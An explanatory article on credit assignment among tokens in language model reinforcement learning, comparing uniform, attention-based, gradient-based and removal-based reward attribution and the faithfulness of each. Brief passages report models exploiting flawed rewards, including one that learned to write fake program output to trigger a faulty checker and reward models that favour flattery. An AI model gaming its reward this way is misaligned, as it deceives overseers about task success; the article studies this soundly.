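# Unfaithful attribution and systematically misplaced credit in language model reinforcement learning

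## What does it mean to misplace credit among tokens?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. It arises in language model training because a model may write thousands of words and receive a single number, the reward, for all of them. Training has to convert that number into an increase or decrease in the probability of each word at its position. Usually, all the words in a response are treated alike. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several methods that divide the reward unequally, giving more of it to the words that seem to have contributed more. These methods can divide the reward wrongly, in which case training strengthens words that contributed little and neglects words that contributed a lot.

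### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text so far, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, fits this process easily. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. The policy is the model's way of choosing actions, which here is its set of probabilities.

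The reward can come from people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a second network, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The fitting usually assumes that the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first response with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, so a response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. People compare finished responses, so the reward model learns to score finished responses, and the reward at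 every token before the last is zero.

In mathematics and programming, an answer checker often replaces the reward model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the checker either extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It then returns 1 or 0. That one digit scores a text that can range from about 500 tokens for school arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems (Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*).

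Once the score is in, training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The core of the change is a sum over tokens:

$$u = \sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gave the token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiplier $c_t$ as the token's credit. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context, negative credit makes it less likely, and a token with zero credit adds nothing to the update.

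The simplest choice of credit is the reward itself, but subtracting a baseline, some estimate of the reward to expect, makes learning much less noisy. The subtraction does no harm on average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short proof: a baseline $b$ that ignores the chosen token contributes $b\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to the expected update, the probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose one response out of four is correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so every token of the correct response gets credit 0.75 and every token of the other three gets −0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in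 the group, which rescales these numbers.)

### Why uniform credit reinforces filler

That calculation does not depend on a token's position or function. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that all tokens in a response receive the same credit if the reward comes only at the end and GRPO does not discount it for delay. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) gives an example in which the phrase "Let me think" gets the same credit as the calculation "23+45=68" on which the answer depends. Singh and colleagues note that when a solution sets a problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last line, all the correct lines are penalized too.

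It would be easy to conclude that uniform credit teaches a model to write filler. On average it doesn't. Suppose the model has to choose between "So" and "Thus", and the choice has no bearing on the reward. Some responses with "So" will do better than the group and some worse, and the pushes in the two directions cancel. In symbols, the expected update at that point is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigl(q(s,a) - b\bigr)$$

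where $q(s,a)$ is the average reward after choosing token $a$. If $q$ is the same for every token, the bracket comes outside the sum and multiplies the gradient of 1, which is zero.

The problem with uniform credit is noise. Chance pushes tokens up or down, and these effects cancel out only over many samples. A training step may have only eight responses per prompt, each with thousands of tokens affected this way. Zhang calls uniform credit a "crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter responses. A method that credits the right tokens should learn faster from the same samples, but one that credits the wrong tokens may do worse than uniform credit because its errors may not cancel out.

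### Dividing the reward

Redistribution splits a response's single reward into shares for its tokens. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The model's response begins with "Yes" and earns 0.8. Ordinarily, the end-of-text token receives the whole 0.8, while "Yes", the token that matters most to the score, receives zero.

Any redistribution needs an attribution, a score for how much each token contributed, and researchers have tried several sources for it:

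- Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how strongly each token's representation feeds into a later computation. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each token a share of the reward in proportion to its attention weight in the reward model's last layer.
- Gradients measure how sensitive the reward model's score is to small changes in its input. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use them to estimate how the score would change if a blank token stood in a token's place, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use them to ask whether the push that GRPO is about to give a token would raise the score.
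- Removal tests delete or mask a piece of text and measure what changes. Cao and Zhang (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the reward by Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a piece's contribution over many combinations of the other pieces.
- Differences between partial scores come from running the reward model on the unfinished response after each token, as Li and colleagues do, and paying the token whatever it added.

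The methods then use these shares differently in training. Chan and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, give the shares as rewards along the response, and the learning algorithm computes each token's credit from the rewards that follow it. Hu and colleagues multiply each token's GRPO credit by a weight, and Wu and colleagues add a token-level term to it. The effect of an error in the shares depends on how they are used. For example, Chan and colleagues argue that their rewards leave the best possible policy unchanged, but this claim is about the policy that perfect training would reach, and it does not make the shares accurate.

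### Two gaps between credit and merit

Chan and colleagues describe attention as showing which tokens the reward model "focused on", and infer that those tokens deserve more of the reward. This inference can fail if the attribution does not reflect what the reward model relied on, or if the reward model relied on something that did not make the response better.

The first gap is a failure of faithfulness, a term from the study of how to explain neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor correct answers, since an explanation should be as accurate for a model's mistakes as for its successes. By this standard, checking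 whether the tokens a method highlights look sensible does not test its faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a testable definition, in which a faithful attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input. The definition also requires that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. If removing a token produces a sentence unlike anything the reward model has scored, the drop in score partly reflects how unfamiliar the altered sentence is.

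With an answer checker, it is less obvious what an attribution should be faithful to. The checker evaluates only the final answer, so deleting a line of working doesn't change the verdict. Khandoga and colleagues therefore run their removal test on the language model, masking a span of reasoning and measuring how far the model's probability for the answer falls. In 3.5% of the 13,737 spans they examined, masking the span made the answer more probable. Uniform credit reinforces even these spans whenever the answer is correct.

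There is plenty of evidence for the second gap, between the reward model's score and the quality of the response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. When they put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at preferring correct answers to wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a tendency to favour longer responses when the length adds nothing, and bulleted lists where prose would suit better. Answer checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of the responses that a checker had rejected were correct. The checker had most often rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

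Making attribution faithful does not fix a flawed reward model, or vice versa. If a reward model gives extra points for flattery, a perfectly faithful attribution will assign those points to the flattering words, and training will reinforce them. An unfaithful attribution might assign the same points to the facts in the response and do some good by accident. Someone who looks only at the trained model could easily blame the wrong component.

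The effect of removing a piece of text is a good standard for whether an attribution is faithful to what the reward model relied on, but only a rough guide to what the language model should have written. A removal test changes one piece of a finished text and holds the rest fixed, whereas the quantity $q(s,a)$ in the derivation above lets the rest of the text vary. For example, "Yes" at the start of a response matters partly because of the sentence it leads the model to write. Zhang warns against combining such different quantities into one unspecified number called "credit", which seems right.

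### Random and systematic error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines two kinds of error in an answer checker. An error is random if nothing about the question or the response helps predict it beyond whether the answer is right. It is systematic if it depends on other features of the question and the response, such as whether a certain word appears.

Random checker errors mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose a checker randomly passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.1, so the difference that training learns from shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favors right answers. Systematic errors are different because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, deliberately adding errors to a perfect checker. Moderate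 random errors delayed learning but barely changed final performance. When the checker passed any response containing "Certainly", learning stalled early. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Those experiments corrupted the judgment of whole responses, which is the second gap, so they don't measure attribution error. Their definitions of random and systematic error still apply, though. A token's error is its share of the credit minus its removal effect. The errors are random if, among tokens with equal removal effects, they scatter around zero regardless of what the tokens are. They are systematic if their average depends on some feature of the text, such as whether the token is a punctuation mark or comes at the start.

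An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model responds "Great question! The capital is Canberra." The reward model gives this 1.0. Treat the response as four parts, and suppose that removing each part in turn lowers the score by the amounts in the second column, which here add up to the full reward. (Real removal effects need not, since parts of a text interact.)

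| Part | Removal effect | Attention share | Attention error | Uniform share | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| "The capital is" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| "Canberra" | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 | −0.55 |
| Full stop | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The attention shares add up to 1.0, so the method preserves the total reward and its errors add up to zero. But "Canberra" receives 0.6 less than it earned, with 0.2 going to the greeting and 0.4 to a full stop that contributed nothing. Uniform credit misplaces slightly less, 0.55, and spreads it over all three other parts.

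The first row shows both gaps. The reward model added 0.1 for the greeting, so a faithful attribution must report that 0.1, even though a greeting does nothing for a person who wants to know the capital of Australia. The 0.1 is an error in the reward model, and the further 0.2 is an error in the attribution.

One response cannot show whether the attention errors are random or systematic. They are random if the excess shares fall in different places across many responses, but systematic if they keep falling on greetings and full stops. By that test uniform credit is also systematically wrong, since it always gives the full stop too much. Its errors cancel, though, because the full stop gets the same share in good and poor responses, so the negative credit from the poor ones offsets the positive credit from the good ones. An attention share can differ between a good and a poor response to the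 same question, so the positive and negative credit may not cancel.

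## Do attention weights show what a reward model relied on?

The attention shares in the Canberra example are invented. Real ones come from a method Chan and colleagues call Attention Based Credit. Whether it credits the right tokens depends on what an attention weight measures.

### How Attention Based Credit works

Most reward models are transformers, the same kind of network as the language models they score. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and updates it in each layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the reward model computes the score from the vector at the final position.

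To update the final position, a head computes a query vector $q$ for that position, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for every position $i$. The attention weight on position $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.

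Attention Based Credit turns these weights into rewards as follows:

1. Run the reward model on the finished response, and keep the score $r$ and the last layer's attention weights from the final position.
2. Average each token's weight over the heads.
3. Drop the weights on the prompt and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This gives each token $t$ of the response a share $a_t$.
4. Pay token $t$ the reward

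$$\hat r_t = \beta\, a_t\, r + (1-\beta)\, r\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]$$

where $T$ is the last token and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The mixing weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the whole reward arrives at the end, as usual, and at 1 the attention shares determine everything. In the Canberra example, with $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the greeting gets 0.15, "The capital is" 0.05, "Canberra" 0.10 and the full stop 0.70, made up of 0.20 for its share and 0.50 for coming last. The total is 1 whatever the value of $\beta$.

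The method adds almost no computation, because the reward model already computes the weights. Chan and colleagues use the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the final prediction, and they leave open whether some heads would work better. Their experiments measure how well the language model trains, but don't test whether a token's share of the reward matches the effect of removing that token.

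### Why a large weight can have a small effect

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so a token with a large weight but a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reward model has a single head, each part of the Canberra response occupies one position, and the score is the sum of the parts' contributions.

| Part | Attention weight | Effect on the score per unit of weight | Contribution |
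|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| "The capital is" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| "Canberra" | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Full stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The contributions add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, Attention Based Credit assigns a reward of 0.40 to the full stop, which contributed 0.04, and 0.20 to "Canberra", which contributed 0.80.

A token's value vector can also lower the score, but its attention weight can't show this because weights are never negative. Suppose a response contains an insult with a weight of 0.2 and an effect of −3 per unit of weight. The insult lowers the score by 0.6, but if the total is still positive, it receives a fifth of the positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score, so the good and bad parts of a response are rewarded or penalized together. They point out that a mixed response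 should score near zero, which makes the misplaced rewards small. They also suggest replacing attention with an attribution method that can report negative contributions, though this requires more computation.

Their reassurance holds only if a score of zero means "neither good nor bad". The usual way of fitting a reward model doesn't guarantee that, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but raises the insult's reward by 1.0, so developers would have to centre the scores first.

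The last layer's attention weights are also hard to interpret because each position's vector has by then absorbed information from other positions. In a network that processes text from left to right, the vector at a full stop can contain a summary of the sentence before it, so a large weight there might reflect "Canberra" rather than the punctuation. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at the final position, so if earlier layers have already brought the decisive information there, the last layer's weights don't show it.

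So a large weight on a full stop has at least two possible explanations. The full stop may contribute nothing, or its position may carry the content of a whole sentence. Attention Based Credit gives credit to the full stop in both cases.

### Weights and vector lengths in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much the value vectors matter in BERT, a 2018 network that learns by filling in missing words. Using 992 passages from Wikipedia, they compared each token's attention weight in each head with the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. They computed this vector after the linear step that follows the head, so it is what the token would add to the output at a weight of 1. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

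BERT's input contains a marker at the start and another after each paragraph. These markers, along with full stops and commas, had remarkably large weights, but they generally contributed little once Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the weights by the vector lengths. Larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the paragraph markers, −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for full stops and commas, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. One interpretation, which their results support, is that a head places weight on these tokens when it has nothing useful to add, because its weights must sum to 1. Researchers now call such positions attention sinks.

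Words that were rarer in BERT's training text had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore discounts common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which a method based only on the weights does not measure. Chan and colleagues describe a variant that takes attention from the language model instead of the reward model, and they expect the weights to be lower for prepositions and filler words. In BERT, this was true only to a small extent.

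If reward models resemble BERT here, Attention Based Credit systematically gives too much credit to punctuation and common words. This is a prediction, since BERT is not a reward model and reads text in both directions. Vector length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the score, and two long vectors may cancel out. Still, Kobayashi and colleagues found that in a German-to-English translation system, attention weights multiplied by vector lengths were closer than the weights alone to human judgements of which words correspond.

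### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a network's output dates from 2019 and concerned simpler networks. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary. The networks had one attention layer on top, or at most two.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of removing the word, then measured the correlation between rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with removal effects. On newsgroup posts about hockey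 and baseball, all the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. In general, gradients and removal effects agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

The correlations were much higher when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with one that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This supports the idea that mixing information between positions weakens the link between a weight and the word at its position. A transformer reward model also mixes information between positions in every layer.

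"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the weights determine the prediction by changing them in trained networks without changing anything else. In one negative film review, much of the weight fell on "waste". A different set of weights, which emphasized "was", gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many texts had alternative weights that barely affected the prediction. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception because a few words were decisive, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

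Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. They set weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the network changed its classification. In networks that attend to sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not in about 8% to 12% of cases. The opposite happened in 1% to 3%. In at least 84% of cases, neither removal changed the decision.

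Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for over half of the texts. In networks without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. They worked on text classification and did not test the multi-head attention that transformers use.

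In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the experiments with altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights separately for each text creates a model that no training process produced. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the original.

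They backed this up with four experiments. One showed that some tasks don't need attention. With equal weights on every word, a network classified news articles almost as well as with learned weights, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.960 instead of 0.964. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another experiment, they trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights varied considerably between networks on some of the diabetes records, which made the differences that Jain and Wallace had found there less striking.

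The other two experiments are better evidence that the weights carry information. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained network and imposed them on a simple one that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the simple network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with weights as different as possible. This was harder than altering the weights for one text at a time, and in three of four tasks the simple network did much worse with the resulting weights than with the original ones. On film reviews, it scored 0.700 with the new weights and 0.905 with the originals.

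The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations between attention weights and both gradients and removal effects convincing, and did not contest them. Those correlations are the more relevant result for dividing a reward. Weights that contain some information are enough for someone who wants a rough idea of why a network classified a review as negative. But Attention Based Credit multiplies the reward by the weights, so it needs them to be roughly proportional to each token's effect, and weights can be informative without being proportional.

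The experiment with equal weights would be easy to repeat on a reward model. If the model predicted preferences just as accurately with the last layer's attention weights fixed to be equal, those weights would be a poor basis for assigning credit.

### Learning which heads to trust

A modern language model has hundreds of attention heads, and some may track influence well even if the average doesn't. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head put large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer. Two others put large weights on seemingly unrelated words. The plain average over all heads was highest for a token that looked arbitrary.

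Earlier work by the same group had found that plain averaging attributes some models' output well and others' very badly. Their method, AT2, replaces the average with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to a piece of text $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked random halves of the input, measured how the probability of the original answer changed, and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes. They used 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, which took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, attributing a new answer took less than half the time of a single run.

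Tests of AT2 used three models with between about 4 and 8 billion parameters. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat both the plain average and a gradient method, and performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

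These results undermine two choices in Attention Based Credit: averaging over heads, which assumes that all heads are equally informative, and using only the last layer, which assumes that the informative heads are there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in the middle layers, while those for the other two models were spread more evenly. The formula also allows negative coefficients, so a score could in principle be negative, unlike an attention share.

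AT2 attributes a language model's output, not a reward model's score. Adapting it looks straightforward and could be done by fitting the coefficients to changes in the score instead of changes in probability. But the coefficients would be only as good as the removals used to fit them, and they might become less accurate as training changes the kind of response the language model writes.

### Using attention only to route credit

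*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses attention more modestly. In its tasks, a model reasons and then fills in several fields, each with its own checker. For example, the model estimates from a product listing an item's packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded. GRPO assigns credit uniformly, so a good weight estimate can lose credit because the dimensions were wrong.

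AnchorCredit computes a separate credit for each field and uses attention to decide which credit each sentence of the reasoning gets. It measures the language model's attention from the tokens of each final value back to each sentence, averages over heads and layers, and converts the results into percentages. In one response about earbuds, a sentence estimating the size of the box got 84.0% of its attention from the dimensions, 13.2% from the weight and 2.8% from foldability. It therefore received the dimensions' credit of −0.301, whereas GRPO would have given it +1.623. For another sentence, the attention was split 41.0%, 37.3% and 21.7%. AnchorCredit treats such a split as too even to choose a field and uses the credit for the whole response instead.

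Li and colleagues cite both sides of the 2019 dispute and describe attention only as "an association estimate for credit routing". This limited role avoids some problems with Attention Based Credit. The checkers determine the sign of the credit, so a sentence can receive negative credit even though attention weights are positive. The credit is also not proportional to the weight, so a moderate error in a weight often has no effect. But the method needs a separate reward for each part of the output, which a single-score reward model does not supply.

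Li and colleagues checked the routing against labels from another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which marked the fields each sentence concerned. When AnchorCredit picked a main field for a sentence, it agreed with the label 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a gradient method. Serrano and Smith had found gradients better than attention, but they had measured changes in the network's decisions. Agreement with labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so the 92% doesn't show that removing a sentence would have changed the field.

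The same labels were also used to compare layers, this time with a choice made for every sentence. In Qwen3.5-4B, averaging attention over all available layers agreed with the labels for 94.3% of sentences, and using only the last two layers agreed for 84.0%. In Gemma4 E4B, all layers together reached 93.8% and the last third reached 84.0%. The early layers reached 93.1% in Qwen but only 75.1% in Gemma, so a choice of layers that suits one model may not suit another.

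## Do gradients or removal tests give truer attributions?

AT2 turns attention weights into good attributions by fitting them to the measured effects of removals. A more direct approach is to ignore attention and find how much the score would change without a given token. Calculating this exactly for every token of a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 extra runs of the reward model, so researchers either estimate the changes from gradients or divide the response into pieces larger than a token.

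### Estimating every replacement at once

Wu and colleagues estimate the answers from gradients in a method called P2T (process to token). It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. At the input of this model, a vector called an embedding represents each token. P2T defines the influence of token $i$ as

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$$

where $E$ is the list of embeddings, $R$ is the score, and $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same list with a null token, one that should carry no content, in place of token $i$. A positive influence means that the token raised the score. P2T then estimates the influence with a first-order Taylor approximation:

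$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E) \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The gradient method measures the slope of the score at the real token's embedding $e_i$ and assumes the slope stays constant up to the null token's embedding $e_\varnothing$. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every token.

To get shares, P2T drops the signs:

$$w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad \text{token reward} = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s$$

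Here $R_s$ is the score of the step and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. Each token receives the step's score plus a bonus that depends on its share, and training adds the result to the token's GRPO credit. Take a step that scores 0.6 and has three tokens, with invented influences:

| Token | Influence | Share | P2T reward | Reward if the sign is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
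| Second | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Third | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The third token lowered the score of a good step, but it gets a larger bonus than the second token, which raised the score. For the same reason, a token that kept a step's negative score from falling further gets an extra penalty.

The bonuses in a step always add up to half the step's score. In a 50-token step, that is about 1% of the tokens' total reward, although a token with a large share gets noticeably more than its neighbours. Wu and colleagues keep the step's score in the formula to limit the damage from noisy estimates.

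### The null token and the lost sign

Wu and colleagues tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO without a process reward model reached 48.0%.

| Token-level reward | Null token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step's score only | none | 50.6 |
| P2T | padding token | 53.8 |
| P2T | average of all embeddings | 52.5 |
| P2T | all zeros | 51.4 |
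| P2T | end-of-turn marker | 50.3 |
| P2T with signs | padding token | 52.6 |

The choice of null token changed accuracy by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points gained from adding token shares. With the end-of-turn marker, the shares did no better than giving every token the step's score. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker signals a finished response, which affects the reward model's score, while the zero and average vectors did not appear in the model's training. An influence score therefore compares two tokens, and a poor choice of null token can cancel the benefit. The quality of the reward model mattered about as much, with accuracy falling from 53.8% to 52.4% and 50.0% when two other process reward models were used.

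The signed version trained a model that was 1.2 points less accurate, even though it should be more faithful because it separates tokens that raised the score from tokens that lowered it. Wu and colleagues think the cause may be an imbalance between the positive and negative terms within a step. With signs, the bonuses no longer add up to a fixed fraction of the step's score, so the total reward depends on the mix of signs.

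The gradient may also estimate the size of an influence better than its sign. If it gives the wrong sign for an important token in a good step, the signed version turns a deserved bonus into a penalty, while the unsigned version is unaffected. Alternatively, the signs may be correct about the reward model but still guide training poorly. For example, a remark such as "wait, that can't be right" might lower a step's score yet lead the language model to the correct answer.

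These explanations have different implications for faithfulness, and the training result doesn't show which is right. Wu and colleagues did not compare their estimates with the exact score changes, which would take only a few hundred runs for a sample of steps. They also report one accuracy for each setting and don't report how much it varies between training runs. P2T beat plain GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, but that advantage includes the benefit of the step scores.

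### Where the straight line fails

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a word is a large one. The estimate is least accurate when the score has levelled off, which is called saturation. Suppose the score is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ measures how strongly the reward model detects a correct answer, and "Canberra" raises $x$ from 0 to 5. Removing the word would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.50, a drop of 0.49. The slope at $x = 5$ is only 0.0066, so the Taylor estimate is 5 × 0.0066, or 0.03. The decisive word appears unimportant because the score is already close to its maximum.

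Interpretability researchers have tested the same shortcut more thoroughly. In activation patching, they replace the value of one internal component with its value from a different input, then measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. *AtP* (2024) reports that the estimate misses many important components that feed into attention weights, because the function that computes those weights saturates. The paper proposes calculating the change in the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

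The agreement between estimated and measured effects varies widely. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects, though they were useful for finding the parts of a network that perform a task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.089 in one of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of altered input, the gradient estimate was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative. For the other types, the estimates were reasonable in the early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

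These experiments show that a developer can't assume the shortcut works on a new model without checking it, but they don't give an error rate for P2T because they concern components inside other kinds of model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) suggests a check that needs little compute. The method estimates every effect from gradients, flags the components whose estimates look unreliable, and corrects only those estimates, using a second-order term to account for the curvature that a straight line ignores. A version for credit assignment could run the exact replacement for the flagged tokens.

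Integrated Gradients also addresses saturation, by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a blank, to the real one. In the example above, it recovers the full 0.49. But the result depends on the baseline, and P2T's results with different null tokens suggest how much that choice can matter.

### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

An attribution can look sensible without depending on what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this and applied them to image classifiers. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones and checks whether the attribution changes. The second does the same check with a network trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back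 through the network, gave almost the same picture when the parameters were random.

The result for gradients multiplied by the input is the most relevant to P2T. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, the signed ranking of pixels lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar because the input dominated the product. P2T also multiplies a gradient by a quantity taken from the input, the difference between two embeddings, and then takes the absolute value. Its shares may therefore partly reflect how far a token's embedding lies from that of the padding token, regardless of how the reward model scores the response. This could be tested without training a language model, by randomizing the reward model's upper layers and recomputing the shares.

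Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, since random numbers would pass it too. The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

A more general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to attributions with two properties:

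- An attribution is complete if the scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for networks of ordinary complexity, no method with both properties is guaranteed to beat random guessing at inferring how small changes to a feature's current value affect the output.

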